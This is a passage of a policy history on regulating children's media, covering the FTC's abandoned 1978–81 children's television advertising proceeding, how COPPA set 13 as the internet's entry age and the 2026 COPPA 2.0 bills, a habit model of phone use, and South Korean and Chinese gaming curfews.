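Toy makers also warned in October 1978 that the changes could threaten jobs, according to a newspaper item described in Reed's *Toy Manufacturers and Television Advertising in 1978*. Advertisers sued to remove Pertschuk from the proceeding, and a district judge disqualified him for bias because of a speech he had given about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the ruling, but Pertschuk withdrew anyway to make the proceeding look fair, leaving only four commissioners to vote.

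The most damaging attack came from outside the industries. On 1 March 1978, eight weeks before the FTC published its formal notice, the Washington Post said in an editorial that it accepted the aim of reducing the sugar children ate but called the plan "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny". It argued that the FTC was trying to protect children from their parents' weaknesses, and that this was not the government's business. An advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk with delight that the editorial had come "not from our guys but from their guy".

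### Congress intervenes

In the autumn of 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings where industries under FTC investigation could air their complaints. Many of the complaints had nothing to do with children. Funeral directors objected to a proposed rule that would make them disclose prices, and used-car dealers objected to one on defects and warranties. Sunkist, the citrus growers' cooperative, was trying to escape an antitrust case. The committee then approved a bill that would end the children's advertising proceeding, and in February 1980 the full Senate rejected an amendment that would have saved the proceeding.

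President Carter had promised to veto any bill that crippled the FTC. On 24 April he met the senators and representatives who were negotiating the final text and told them, issue by issue, what he would accept. The children's proceeding fared worse than most. Some of Carter's staff had been uneasy about it from the start, and Pertschuk thought they were willing to sacrifice it to save the rest. Congress had let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC closed briefly around the beginning of May. Newspapers ran pictures of its lawyers packing case files into boxes.

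Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. It restricted the FTC's power over advertising in several ways:

- The FTC could not issue a rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in "any substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that the advertising was unfair. This clause had no end date.
- It could not spend money in the fiscal years 1980 to 1982 on starting any new rule against unfair advertising, for any audience.
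- It had to stop work on the children's proceeding until it published the text of a proposed rule. The 1978 notice had only invited comments on possible approaches.

The FTC could still base a rule on deception. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) pointed out in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that it could also still bring cases against particular companies for unfair advertising.

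When reporters at the White House asked what the change would mean, Senator Robert Packwood, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, pushed his way to the microphone. He said the country would have "a generation of kids with rotten teeth and cancerous lungs", and that the advertising, sugar and tobacco industries were behind the change.

### The mixed-audience problem

The staff went back through the record to see whether deception alone could support a rule. In March 1981 they reported that children aged six and under do not understand that commercials are meant to persuade them. A warning inside the commercial would not help these children, so a ban was the only effective remedy. But the staff could not find a workable way to define which commercials a ban should cover.

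The obvious method was to ban commercials in any programme where young children made up more than a certain share of the audience. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) gives the figures for network programmes at most of the possible cut-offs, and Westen gives the figure for the last one.

| Young children's share of the audience that would trigger the ban | Network programmes covered |
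|---|---|
| 50% | 1, *Captain Kangaroo* |
| 30% | 1, *Captain Kangaroo* |
| 20% | 24, mostly on weekend mornings |
| About 19% | All of Saturday morning |

A high cut-off would have achieved almost nothing, and would have removed the commercials from a programme that educators admired. A low one would have covered cartoons for which about 80% of the audience were older children and adults, who could understand commercials. It would still have missed most of young children's viewing, because only 13% of that took place on weekend mornings. Beales, an FTC economist in 1978, had written an FTC study of commercials on local stations, and he says the pattern there was essentially the same.

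The staff also considered a ban on commercials "aimed at" young children, but could not decide whether that should depend on the advertiser's intention or the commercial's effect. A ban on advertising during the programmes young children liked best would have applied to *I Love Lucy*, a family comedy, but not to the Saturday cartoons.

The remedies for older children failed for different reasons. Tooth decay depends on how much sugar a food contains, how often children eat it and how well it sticks to their teeth, so a ban that followed the dental evidence might have stopped advertisements for raisins and allowed them for fizzy drinks. Dental researchers had no agreed method of ranking foods by how much decay they cause. The staff also had little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugared food. To justify compulsory health messages, they needed evidence that soft-drink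 commercials shaped children's long-term ideas about nutrition, which they could not provide.

The mixed audience was partly a result of established use, since advertising rewarded broadcasters for mixing age groups, as ACT had complained. If the FCC had granted ACT's 1970 request for separate programmes by age group, the FTC could have applied a ban to the programmes for pre-school children. But young children also watched television with their families, in the evenings and on weekdays, and separate children's programmes would not have changed that.

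The difficulty also depended on the law. Quebec, whose ban dates from the same year, needed no fixed audience cut-off because its legislators set an age limit and left officials to judge each advertisement. The FTC had to justify its rule by what the youngest children could not understand, without affecting other viewers' programmes, so a narrow audience test was almost unavoidable.

In September 1981 the commissioners ended the proceeding. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in *Impact Of Congressional Review On Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking And Rulemaking Processes* (1982). The report lists the FTC's reasons: the commissioners doubted that they could settle the factual questions, did not want to spend the money trying, and were not sure they could justify any remedy even if they succeeded.

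### Three accounts of the failure

Westen thinks the FTC gave up mainly for political reasons. When the staff began planning in the mid-1970s, consumer protection was popular. By the end of the decade, high inflation and a weak economy had turned opinion against regulation, and Ronald Reagan, elected in 1980, appointed a chairman who opposed the rule. Westen also blames the drafting problems and the decision to put all the remedies into one proceeding, because this united every possible opponent.

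Separating the remedies would probably have helped less than he suggests. The first remedy covered every product, so it alone would have brought the toy, cereal, candy and broadcasting companies into the fight. A proposal limited to sugary food might have kept the toy makers out, though probably not the tobacco companies.

Beales blames the plan's defeat on overreach by the FTC. He directed the agency's consumer protection bureau in 2004, when campaigners were calling for a ban on advertising unhealthy food to children, and he offered KidVid as a warning. In his view, the FTC had succeeded when it dealt with things parents could not control, such as toys that did not work as shown, and had failed when it tried to do the parents' job. He argues that lobbying alone could not have produced such a severe reaction from Congress.

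The language of the time supports this. *The "kid vid" crusade* (Mnookin and Foote, 1980) quotes Pertschuk as saying that, legal theory aside, the FTC had acted from a conviction that children's advertising was "inherently unfair". In *Association of National Advertisers Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, federal appeals judge MacKinnon thought "provocative" a mild word for the staff report that started the proceeding. MacLeod, who also once directed an FTC bureau, and colleagues compared that report with the final one. The initial report had called advertising to children "unconscionable" and found nothing to justify it. The final report acknowledged that children can learn from truthful advertising, and left out the earlier claim that commercials cause conflict between parents and children.

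Congress treated much more modest rules in a similar way, which overreach does not explain. In May 1982 it struck down the FTC's final used-car rule, which required little more than a window sticker listing the warranty and any major defects the dealer knew about. Even Stanley Cohen, the Washington editor of the trade paper *Advertising Age*, called the campaign against the FTC the "most mindless piece of politics" he had seen in 36 years in Washington, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Long-arm reach of the 'little old lady'*.

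By his own account, Pertschuk was mistaken in expecting few senators to side with advertisers of junk food against children's health, though he knew how powerful the broadcasters were. He was counting on the public to see the proposal as a defence of the family. The Post's editorial made the FTC look like the threat to parents instead, and he thought he could not win once people saw the issue that way. He had also neglected Congress. He had been in office for nearly a year before he called on one important member of the House committee that controlled his budget, and Boggs had already been to see that member.

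But Pertschuk doubts that a more tactful approach would have saved the rule. He says that by late 1979 the House would have passed anything labelled regulatory reform by two to one. He also suspects that politics influenced the staff's 1981 finding that no remedy was feasible. MacLeod and colleagues disagree. They accept that political pressure led the FTC to look again, but they found that it reviewed the evidence carefully and that the evidence was weak. Westen's admission about the drafting supports them on this point, because he still considered the problems unsolved 25 years later.

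### How much entrenched use explains

Established use best explains why the coalition was so large and formed so quickly. Companies that already sell to children through television know what a ban would cost them, and they already have trade associations and lobbyists. Pertschuk's comparison with the funeral rule supports this. That proposal survived in a reduced form, he said, because older voters cared about it, it was simple, and its opponents were small local businesses with little help from the rest of industry. He added that funeral directors, unlike cereal makers, bought little advertising from newspapers and broadcasters, though he did not show that this affected the coverage.

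It is a weaker explanation for the coalition's victory. The turn against regulation also hurt rules that had nothing to do with children, and the election of 1980 would have endangered KidVid in any case. The evidence also mattered. Congress had banned cigarette commercials from television and radio a decade earlier, even though broadcasters earned money from them, after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. But the FTC's staff could not show that commercials for sugared food caused tooth decay. Beales notes that the share of American children with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% over the next two decades. Better dental care and fluoride in the water probably account for much of this, so the figures show only that children's teeth could improve while the advertising continued.

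The ban might well have failed even against a smaller coalition. The coalition's more distinctive achievement was the 1980 Act, because it stopped later commissioners who were friendlier to a ban from trying again on the same legal basis.

### A restriction that has lasted 46 years

Several of the Act's other limits soon disappeared. The freeze on new rules against unfair advertising covered only three fiscal years, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ended the procedure that let Congress veto the FTC's rules. But the clause on children's advertising is still in the U.S. Code, apparently unchanged except that subsection (i) is now subsection (h). The *Children's Health Federal Trade Commission Authority Restoration Act*, a bill in the 2005–2006 Congress, would have repealed the clause but did not become law. The clause does not mention television, so opponents could argue that it also blocks a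 rule against unfair advertising in children's apps or videos.

The FTC has worked around the clause by bringing individual cases. In the early 1990s it acted against commercials in which characters such as Santa Claus and Popeye urged children to call telephone numbers that typically charged their parents $2 for the first minute. Under a 1992 law on these pay-per-call services, the FTC then banned advertising them to children under 12, except for genuine educational services. This ban on advertising to young children covered a much newer and smaller business than breakfast cereal, and the harm was easy to prove because the charges appeared on parents' telephone bills. COPPA later gave the FTC a similarly specific task for websites.

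## How 13 became the age of entry to the internet

COPPA came early by the standards of children's media, taking effect in April 2000, four years before Facebook and seven before the iPhone. The Act requires companies to get a parent's permission before they collect personal information from a child under 13, but it sets no minimum age for using a website. Within about ten years, 13 had become the usual minimum age for social networks and email services, and many parents took it for a safety rating.

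### What the Act requires

COPPA applies to any commercial website or online service for children under 13. It applies to a service with a general audience only if the operator has *actual knowledge* that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

The operator must post a notice of what information it collects and how it uses that information, and must obtain *verifiable parental consent* before collecting any. The Act defines this consent as any reasonable effort, given the available technology, to ensure that a parent receives the notice and agrees. A parent can ask what information the operator holds and refuse any further use of it. The operator cannot require a child to give more information than a game or prize needs, and it must keep the data secure. The Act makes small exceptions to the consent requirement, such as for replying once to a child's question if the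 operator does not keep the child's contact details. *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0")* (Zweifel-Keegan and Hales, 2026) shows the Act's text beside the two bills that would now amend it.

The FTC enforces the Act, and state attorneys general can also sue. By 2019 the maximum civil penalty was more than $42,000 per violation.

The actual-knowledge test avoided the mixed-audience problem that the FTC's staff could not solve in 1981. A website deals with each user separately, so Congress could write a duty that applied to individual children and not to adults. But the duty depended on what the company knew, and the company had considerable control over that.

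### From 16 to 13

Edward Markey, then a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wanted to put a privacy bill of rights for all consumers into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Opponents removed it, and he decided to seek one for children only. His first bill defined a child as anyone under 16, according to Jargon's (2019) Wall Street Journal article, *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*.

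Online retailers objected that the bill would cut them off from a lucrative market. Civil liberties groups also objected, because a teenager who needed a parent's permission might not be able to look up birth control or abortion, or find help with abuse at home. Kathryn Montgomery ran the Center for Media Education, the group that had pushed the FTC to investigate children's websites. She told Jargon that she had agreed with those concerns, and that industry and civil liberties groups rarely wanted the same thing.

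Lee Peeler, an FTC official who helped to write COPPA, gave a different reason for choosing 13. Regulators had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb in marketing to children since the 1970s, and he said research supported it by showing that children of 8 to 12 could tell advertising from other content. That research is a weak basis for a privacy law, because a child may recognise a commercial without knowing what a company will do with her home address. Drawing on earlier media led Congress to adopt an age that regulators had chosen for a different problem.

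The evidence before Congress also concerned young children. Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, reviewed the legislative record in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*. Senator Richard Bryan, the lead sponsor, told the Senate in July 1998 that some sites asked children for their pets' names and how much time they spent alone after school. One site in the FTC's survey asked whether a child's parents owned mutual funds, and posted the full names, ages and home towns of contest winners. Montgomery told senators about a Batman site that asked children to be good citizens of Gotham by filling in a "census". Because the FTC had surveyed sites aimed at children, it had much less evidence about the privacy of 15-year-olds, who mostly used the same sites as adults.

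Nobody has fully explained the final choice of 13. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that public-interest organisations encouraged the committee to set the age at 13, but that the details are unclear. Markey told the Journal that 13 "was too young and I knew it was too young then", but that it was the best he could get. He was speaking two decades later, while sponsoring a bill to protect older children, so he had a reason to remember it that way. Montgomery's account of the opposition is more persuasive because she partly shared the opponents' concerns.

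### From a privacy threshold to an entry age

When a 12-year-old tried to sign up with a general-audience company, COPPA required the company either to contact a parent, check that the parent was genuine and keep records of the consent, or to turn the child away. Companies that served mainly children, such as Club Penguin and Neopets, had to comply, so they either limited what children could do on the site or asked a parent for a credit card. For companies whose customers were mostly adults, consent was expensive and a mistake could bring a fine, so many of them banned under-13s in their terms of service.

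In 2011, Facebook's terms barred children under 13 from using the site. A child who entered a birthdate that made her younger than 13 got a message saying that she was ineligible. The FTC's staff advised sites to ask for age without hinting at the right answer, and to set a cookie so that a child could not immediately go back and enter a different date. These measures do not stop a child who enters a false date the first time.

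The *self-declared age*, a birthdate that nobody checks, suited the companies. If a 12-year-old claimed to be 18, the company did not have actual knowledge that she was a child and had no obligations to her parents. Checking could only make things worse for the company, because it would have to delete the account of every child it found or contact the child's parents. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes other services that maintained they were not for children and did not ask users how old they were.

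Facebook did remove some children. A former FTC commissioner on its advisory board said in 2011 that it was removing 20,000 under-age users a day, though that figure is hard to reconcile with the millions who remained. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Facebook banned under-13s only because of COPPA and that he would fight the law at some point.

The FTC knew that children lied about their ages. During its 2005 review of the COPPA rule, some commenters raised the issue, others said it was not a problem in practice, and one said nobody could prevent it. The FTC considered age verification in that review and again in 2010, and recommended no action either time.

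Meanwhile, parents began to read the age limit of 13 as advice. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center interviewed families over five years and found that almost all misunderstood the requirement. Only the most educated and technically knowledgeable knew that it had anything to do with privacy, according to the center's *How 13 Became the Internet’s Age of Adulthood* (2019). Others thought it worked like a film rating, and some decided their own child was mature enough to be an exception.

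### Parents who helped their children lie

In July 2011 danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and New York University, and three colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents and guardians who had children aged 10 to 14 living with them. They asked each parent about one child, the one closest to 12 if there were several. They wanted to know whether children were getting round Facebook's age limit with their parents' help or against their parents' wishes.

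Of the parents surveyed, 36% knew that their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and 68% of those parents had helped. Parents reported that 19% of 10-year-olds, 32% of 11-year-olds and 55% of 12-year-olds had accounts. Among the parents of 12-year-olds with accounts, 82% had known when the child signed up and 76% had helped to create the account.

The survey probably understates how many children had accounts and overstates how many had their parents' approval, because parents who didn't know about a child's account would have answered that there wasn't one. The respondents also came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may have been more comfortable with the internet than most parents, even after the answers were weighted to match the national population. Neither problem is big enough to undermine the main finding, and the eSafety figures from Australia, gathered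 thirteen years later, fit the same pattern.

The age limit had some effect. A 2011 Pew survey found that 45% of online American 12-year-olds used a social network, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds. Use would rise with age even without a limit, but a 37-point gap between the two ages suggests that many families waited until their child turned 13. In Europe, social network use among under-13s was generally higher in countries where the most popular network had no age restriction.

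So the ban delayed some children, but those who lied about their age lost the protection that Congress had intended for them. Because they were posing as teenagers or adults, companies could collect their data without asking a parent. Their parents could not honestly sign them up for a safer version, because Facebook had none for 12-year-olds. And boyd and colleagues argue that when a parent helps a child lie at sign-up, both learn that online rules don't matter.

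They conclude that privacy laws should not depend on age at all, but the survey shows only that an age rule works badly when companies can satisfy it by asking for a birthdate and parents disagree with it. An age rule might work better if companies had to consider other evidence of age, or if parents could sign their children up without lying, but the survey could not test such a rule.

### Enforcement and amendments

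COPPA has worked best against companies that plainly served children or had knowingly collected their data. In 2018 the FTC settled with a site for aspiring actors that had allegedly asked more than 100,000 users under 13 for details such as their waist and hip measurements, and let adults send them private messages. That year it also settled with the toymaker VTech, whose messaging service for children had almost 638,000 child accounts when a hacker broke into the company's network. In 2019 it brought a case against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. Musical.ly had allegedly let adults find children within 50 miles and message them. Bedoya cites these cases as evidence that privacy violations can endanger children.

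The 2019 settlement with YouTube dealt with a harder case. YouTube's terms barred under-13s, and its owner, Google, treated it as a general-audience service, but it carried thousands of channels of cartoons and toy reviews. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of those channels with cookies and shown them targeted advertising without asking their parents, while telling toy companies how popular the site was with children. Google agreed to pay $170 million, then a record for a COPPA case. YouTube also agreed to have channel owners label videos made for children, and it stopped personalised advertising on those videos.

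That settlement avoided the problem of unknown ages by requiring YouTube to treat anyone watching a video for young children as a child, whatever birthdate the account shows. The same approach cannot protect a 12-year-old looking at ordinary posts on Instagram, because the content doesn't indicate that she is a child.

The FTC has amended its COPPA rule twice. The 2013 version expanded the definition of personal information beyond names, addresses and telephone numbers to include photographs, videos, precise location and the cookies that track a user between websites. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, had also pushed unsuccessfully for a higher age. The FTC adopted the second set of amendments in January 2025, and they took full effect on 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). They add biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints to the definition, and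 stop companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. The limit on keeping information followed a 2023 case in which the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely.

Neither set of amendments changed the age of 13 or the actual-knowledge test, the two provisions that had shaped how companies behaved. The FTC could update nearly everything else in the COPPA rule, but these two are in the statute, so only Congress can change them.

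### COPPA 2.0

Markey, a senator since 2013, has spent most of that time trying to change the age and the knowledge test. The Do Not Track Kids Act, which he first proposed in 2011, kept parental consent for children under 13. It would also have required companies to get consent from users aged 13 to 17, but not from their parents, according to *Children and Teen Online Privacy*, from Markey's office. This answered the civil liberties objection of 1998, because a teenager could agree to a website's terms without telling anyone at home. In 2019, Markey and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill known as COPPA 2.0, and in 2021 Markey tried again with another Republican, Bill Cassidy. Both bills covered ages 13 to 15.

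In July 2024 the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 together with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3. KOSA would have made platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Republican leaders in the House thought this duty of care might violate the First Amendment, and the House did not act on either bill.

The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 again on 5 March 2026, this time as a standalone bill and by unanimous consent. The House included its own version in a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it passed by 267 to 117 on 29 June.

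| | Current law | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent must consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Teenager consents | No rule | 13 to 16 | 14 to 17 |
| When a general-audience company has duties | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances | The company knew or should have known |
| Status | In force since 2000 | Passed Senate, March 2026 | Passed House, June 2026 |

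Both texts would also ban advertising that uses a child's or teenager's personal information to target them. They differ most on 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A 13-year-old could agree to an app's data collection under the Senate text but would need a parent to agree under the House text. Only the House text would give 17-year-olds new rights.

The change to the knowledge test matters more than either age. Suppose a girl enters a false birthdate, then fills her profile with photographs from her primary school and wishes for her eleventh birthday. At present a company can rely on the birthdate unless it actually learns that it is false. Under both texts, the test would be whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have realised that she was a child. An earlier House draft kept the actual knowledge test for most companies and applied a tougher standard only to the largest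 platforms. The June version dropped that distinction, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection* (2026).

Civil liberties groups fear that the new test will lead to identity checks for everybody. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that services would rely on driving licences, passports and facial scans to protect themselves, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Senate text explicitly does not require companies to verify users' ages or collect more information about them. That limits what the FTC can demand, but a cautious company might still decide that checking is safer.

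By mid-November neither text had become law. Most of the dispute was about other parts of the KIDS Act. KOSA's Senate sponsors objected that the House had removed the duty of care, and they declared the bill "dead" in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

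### Why the age has stayed at 13

Children's habits cannot explain why Congress chose 13, because children had hardly any online habits to protect in 1998. Companies already valued teenagers as customers, but teenagers did not yet rely on websites to keep up with friends. Even so, COPPA's supporters could not get the age set at 16. If the same objections were enough to defeat a higher age before social media existed, they might also explain why attempts to raise it have failed since.

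Habit could still have made a higher age harder to adopt later. Stephen Balkam, who runs the Family Online Safety Institute, asked Jargon to imagine getting a 14-year-old to come off social media until a parent gave verifiable permission. That difficulty is an obstacle to raising the age of parental consent, but it doesn't explain why Markey's bills, which would have let teenagers consent for themselves, also failed repeatedly. Markey never again proposed parental consent for 15-year-olds. He may have thought that families would no longer accept it, or that the civil liberties groups had been right, and his bills are consistent with either reason.

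Industry opposition better explains why the teenage bills kept dying in committee. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, opposed COPPA 2.0, though Google now supports it, according to Engadget's *COPPA 2.0 passes the Senate again, unanimously this time*. Companies stood to lose targeted advertising to teenagers and the protection of not knowing users' ages. The Senate still passed the bill in 2024 and 2026. The immediate obstacle both times was the House, which disagreed with the Senate mainly over KOSA. If Congress had voted on teenage privacy alone, it might already have replaced the under-13 cutoff.

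Free-speech concerns have lasted longest. In 1998 they were about teenagers who needed information without their parents finding out, but in 2026 they are mostly about adults who would have to prove their age. This is partly because nearly everyone now has an account, which makes checking everyone's age a much larger intrusion.

Children's established use has done more to weaken the age limit than to keep it at 13. If the House text becomes law, some companies will obtain consent from the parents of 13-year-olds, but others may just change 13 to 14 in their terms of service, and children who want to stay can enter an earlier birthdate. The tougher knowledge test would make that riskier for the company, but it would not stop parents from helping their children lie, and the 2011 survey suggests that many would. The same would probably have happened if Congress had kept Markey's original age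 of 16 with an actual-knowledge test. Facebook would have had good reason to ban everyone under 16, and even more children would have lied about their age.

This is why COPPA fits the Collingridge dilemma awkwardly. Congress acted while the web was young, when, according to the dilemma, a technology is easiest to regulate. It wrote the law for the sites that existed then, which were mostly for children or mostly for adults. Social networks later attracted both children and adults, and the actual-knowledge test gave them a reason to build sign-up pages that did not identify which users were children. Like the British rules that kept old coal wagons on the railways, the law helped preserve a practice that people later wanted to end.

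Other governments have tried different designs. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, in full force since September 2021, covers any commercial online service that under-18s are likely to use, according to Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021). The code applies even if a company's terms of service bar children, as long as they are likely to use the service anyway. California passed a similar law, but in September 2023 a federal judge blocked it while a challenge went ahead. Australia kept a minimum age but raised it to 16 and made platforms responsible for keeping younger children off.

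## How personal habit blunts limits on time: the Korean and Chinese gaming curfews

COPPA's age limit was easy to evade, so its history is weak evidence of how hard children find it to cut back on a daily habit. Limits on time are a more direct test. South Korea and China both restricted the hours when children could play online games, after gaming had become an ordinary pastime. The measured effects were small in South Korea and are disputed in China. Habit may explain this, but so may loopholes in the rules. Which explanation is right matters for timing, because acting early may prevent a habit from forming but doesn't stop a child from logging in with a grandparent's identity.

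### Habit as a stock

Economists model habit as a stock that builds up with use and decays without it. The larger the stock, the more appealing further use becomes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write the rule as:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here ρ (rho) is the share that survives from one period to the next. If it is zero, today's use has no effect on tomorrow's. In the simpler version of their model, a person's use is then:

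use = a + λ × stock

The term a is how much she would use the service without a habit, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the stock adds to that use.

An experiment on phone use gave estimates of about 0.3 for ρ and 1.15 for λ, with time counted in three-week periods. By these estimates, an extra minute of use a day in one period leads to about a third of a minute more a day in the next. Participants started out spending 153 minutes a day on the apps in the study. Habit accounted for an estimated 75 of those minutes, and the other 78 are a, the part that doesn't depend on habit.

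Suppose a government now limits everybody to 60 minutes a day. One person has just got her first phone, and another has used the same apps for years. Apart from habit, their tastes are identical. The table uses the two equations to show how many minutes a day each would choose if the limit were lifted at that point.

| Time since the limit began | New user | Established user |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | 78 | 153 |
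| Weeks 4–6 | 99 | 121 |
| Weeks 7–9 | 105 | 111 |
| Weeks 10–12 | 107 | 109 |

At first, the new user wants 18 minutes a day more than the limit allows, and the established user wants 93 more. But the established user's old habit decays while the new user's permitted hour builds one, and within about three months they want nearly the same amount. In this model, a late limit is much harder to begin than an early one, but not much harder to keep. The danger is that established users will find a way around the limit in the first few weeks, when they have the strongest reason to look for one, and that their habit will then never decay.

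The example assumes that all habit fades at the rate measured in the experiment. A habit that takes years of childhood to form might take years to fade, and an experiment lasting a few months could not detect such slow fading.

### Paying people to use their phones less

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed software that logged every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

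A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the others. The group was still 19 minutes a day below the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. If habit played no part, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

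The researchers also gave 60% of participants, chosen separately, a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, although most users could get extra time by "snoozing" the limit, some only after a wait. Participants weren't paid to use the tool, yet 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict them in the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time moved to other phone apps.

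People who accept a limit on their own future use presumably expect to use more than they would like, which economists call a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues put the results into their model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Without habit, the figure would have been about 24 minutes, so habit roughly doubled the effect by carrying each day's excess into later days.

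The effect of the limits shrank slightly over time, although the model predicted that it would grow each month as people kept to their limits and their habits decayed. Allcott and colleagues suggest that participants' motivation to use the limits may have worn off, or that habit responds differently to limits than to payments. If fading motivation is the reason, a government could not relax its enforcement once old habits had weakened.

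The participants were volunteers aged 18 to 64, so the estimates are only a rough guide to children. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report similar effects among participants under 30, whose average age was 24. They also note that short-video feeds, perhaps the most engaging feature of social media, have grown enormously since 2020. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a uniform time limit would restrict many people who have little trouble controlling their use.

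The brief compares these results with experiments in which people gave up a platform altogether. Four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same gain as the payments produced. In another experiment, in autumn 2020, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. These gains are small, and they came from adults who had agreed to take part. Korean and Chinese children had no choice about their curfews, which gave them more reason to look for ways around them.

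### South Korea's midnight curfew

South Korean legislators proposed a night-time gaming curfew in 2005, but the bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reports that legislators introduced another bill in 2008 and passed it after two years of negotiation, with the age limit lowered from 19 to 16. From 20 November 2011, companies could not provide online games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Offenders risked up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, about $9,000 at the time.

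The Korean curfew came when gaming was already common among children. In a 2011 government survey, 91% of those aged 9 to 14 played games. Only 10% of that age group played between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and some of them presumably stopped before midnight, when the curfew began. The curfew therefore affected few children, and it did not limit play after school.

In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) used survey answers from about 244,000 adolescents between 2011 and 2015. They compared changes among those aged 15 or under with changes among older teenagers, whom the curfew did not cover. Daily internet use fell 3.6 minutes more in the younger group in 2012 and 3.2 minutes more in 2013. By 2014 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and in 2015 it was slightly reversed. They found no change in internet addiction or sleep.

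Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, analysed the same national survey for 2011 and 2012 only. They found that children slept 1.5 minutes more and that their predicted chance of addiction fell by 0.7 percentage points. Such averages can hide larger changes among a few children. If the whole 3.6-minute fall in 2012 came from the tenth of children who played late, each cut about 35 minutes a day. Even then, the benefit lasted only two years.

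Both studies measured time on the internet, which could stay the same if children replaced games with videos. A Korean article from 2014 looked at gaming time itself and found that the curfew had no effect.

About a month after the curfew began, TechSpot reported that a panel commissioned by the website This Is Game considered its impact "nominal" because young players were finding workarounds. Something similar had happened in Thailand, where the government asked companies to stop under-18s playing after 10 p.m. from 2003, and teenagers used other people's identification to get around the limit.

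The curfew never applied to mobile games, so children could also avoid it legally by playing on a phone. The share of Korean players who favoured mobile games had risen from 8% to 15% in the year before the law took effect, so legislators had some warning of this shift.

The curfew ended after a dispute about one game. In 2021 Microsoft, which owns Minecraft, said it would apply the curfew to users under 16 as it merged the game's accounts into its own system. *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains* (Han, 2021) reports that teenagers protested and demands for repeal spread. Ministers announced the repeal that August, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. The industry had complained about the curfew for ten years without getting it repealed, so pressure from established players may have helped end it.

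The ministries themselves gave mostly practical reasons for lifting the curfew. They said that many children now played mobile games, and that children mainly used the internet for videos and social media anyway, as Bahk (2021) reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. The ministries also said the curfew could infringe children's right to make their own decisions.

A voluntary system remains, under which anyone under 18, or a parent, can ask a games company to block play at chosen hours. Kang reports in *Abolition of Game Shutdown Law... Unified into Time Selection System* that the 2021 reforms also let teachers and social workers apply, and that the government planned to let families make one application for all games. The system is close to the self-imposed limits in the American experiment, but the results there may not carry over, because the American researchers walked participants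 through setting their limits and thought the tool alone would have had less effect. The 2014 Korean article found that the voluntary system had no effect on gaming time either.

### China's limits

China went much further and restricted the total time that children could play. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play for no more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. Companies had to check players' real names and ages.

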